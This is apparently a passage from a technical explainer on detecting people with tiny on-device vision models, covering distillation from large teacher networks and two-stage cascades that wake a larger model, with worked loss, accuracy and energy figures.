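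There is less direct evidence about depictions of people. The closest tests come from face recognition. Lorenz and colleagues included the image-processing parts of several vision-language models among their 24 networks, but didn't ask a complete model a question in words. I-FAS, which includes a language model, made few errors on faces from unseen datasets, so large models can learn to tell real faces from depictions when trained to, at least in close-up. For people who are partly out of view, the strongest evidence is still the comparison of large networks on hidden objects, in which even the best network lost much of its accuracy.

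### Copying a large model into a small one

None of these models fits on a microcontroller. Distillation can pass on some of a large model's ability by training a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the large one, the teacher. For a person classifier, the loss could take the same form as with CutMix's mixed labels, with the teacher's probability of "person" as the label. If the teacher gives the legs a probability of 0.9 and the student gives them 0.27, the loss is 1.21. Training can reduce it to 0.33 by raising the student's probability to 0.9.

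The pictures need no human labels, so the company could collect thousands from cameras under desks and have the teacher model label them. But the student model learns only from these pictures, so if none show legs, it may never learn to recognize them, even though the teacher can. The student also copies the teacher's mistakes, so if the teacher classifies posters as people, the student will too.

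*Perception Encoder* used distillation to train its two smaller networks. For a batch of pictures and texts, the teacher and the student each calculated how well every picture matched every text, and training moved the student's results towards the teacher's. Distillation worked better with half the teacher's temperature, which divides the raw scores before softmax, because this made the teacher's probabilities more decisive. For raw scores of 6 and 3, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the larger probability from 95% to 99.8%.

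| Perception Encoder network | Weights | ImageNet | ObjectNet, 113 categories | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest (teacher) | 1.88 billion | 85.4% | 88.2% | 92.6% |
| Middle | 0.32 billion | 83.5% | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| Smallest | 0.09 billion | 78.4% | 71.9% | 62.4% |

The smallest network scores 7 points below its teacher on ImageNet, 16 below on ObjectNet and 30 below on ImageNet-A. It also takes smaller images, which may account for some of the difference. Testing it only on ordinary photographs could miss most of the gap between it and its teacher. Even this network would take up about 90 MB at one byte per weight, 360 times as much as Espressif's person classifier.

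Adapting a large model to one building carries a similar risk. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) notes that further training on one kind of picture can raise accuracy on those pictures but reduce robustness to others. A model adapted to one office might become less accurate in another.

### Waking a larger model

A device can also use two models in turn. A tiny one checks every picture and turns on a larger one, on a more powerful chip or a server, only when it detects a person. This saves energy because the larger model is usually off, and it reduces false alarms because the larger model checks each detection. If the tiny model raises a false alarm on 10% of pictures of empty rooms, and the larger model repeats 2% of those errors, the system raises a false alarm on 0.2% of them.

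The larger model can't correct a miss, because it never receives the picture. The share of people the system detects is

P(both detect) = P(first detects) × P(second detects, given that the first did)

which can't exceed the first model's own detection rate. If the tiny model detects 40% of people whose legs alone are in view, the system detects at most 40% of them, even with a perfect second model.

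Lowering the tiny model's threshold does less harm here than in a single-model system, because the second model can reject the extra false alarms. The table shows the final answers if the toy scorer runs first and the second model is always right.

| Scene | Toy scorer's p | Final answer, threshold 0.5 | Final answer, threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs under a desk | 0.27 | "no person" | "person" |
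| Poster | 0.96 | "no person" | "no person" |
| Coat on a stand | 0.70 | "no person" | "no person" |
| Bare room | 0.12 | "no person" | "no person" |

At the lower threshold, all four answers are correct, but only because the legs have full evidence. If each leg cell had an evidence value of 0.4, p would be 0.17, and the threshold would have to be so close to the bare room's 0.12 that slight changes in an empty room could trigger the larger model.

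Each needless wake-up wastes energy. Suppose the tiny model uses 1 millijoule per picture and the larger one uses 500. If 5% of pictures wake the larger model, the average is 1 + 0.05 × 500 = 26 millijoules per picture. In the room with the poster, every picture wakes the larger model, so the average is 501, slightly more than running the larger model alone. The system could save most of this energy by storing the larger model's rejection of the poster and waking that model again only when the picture changes.

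To catch some of the misses, the system could run the larger model at fixed intervals, regardless of the tiny model's output. Checking every tenth picture would add at most 50 millijoules to the average energy used per picture. With one picture a minute, a woman who sits at her desk for an hour would get about six checks, which is enough for controlling the heating, but someone who crosses the room in ten seconds would probably get none.
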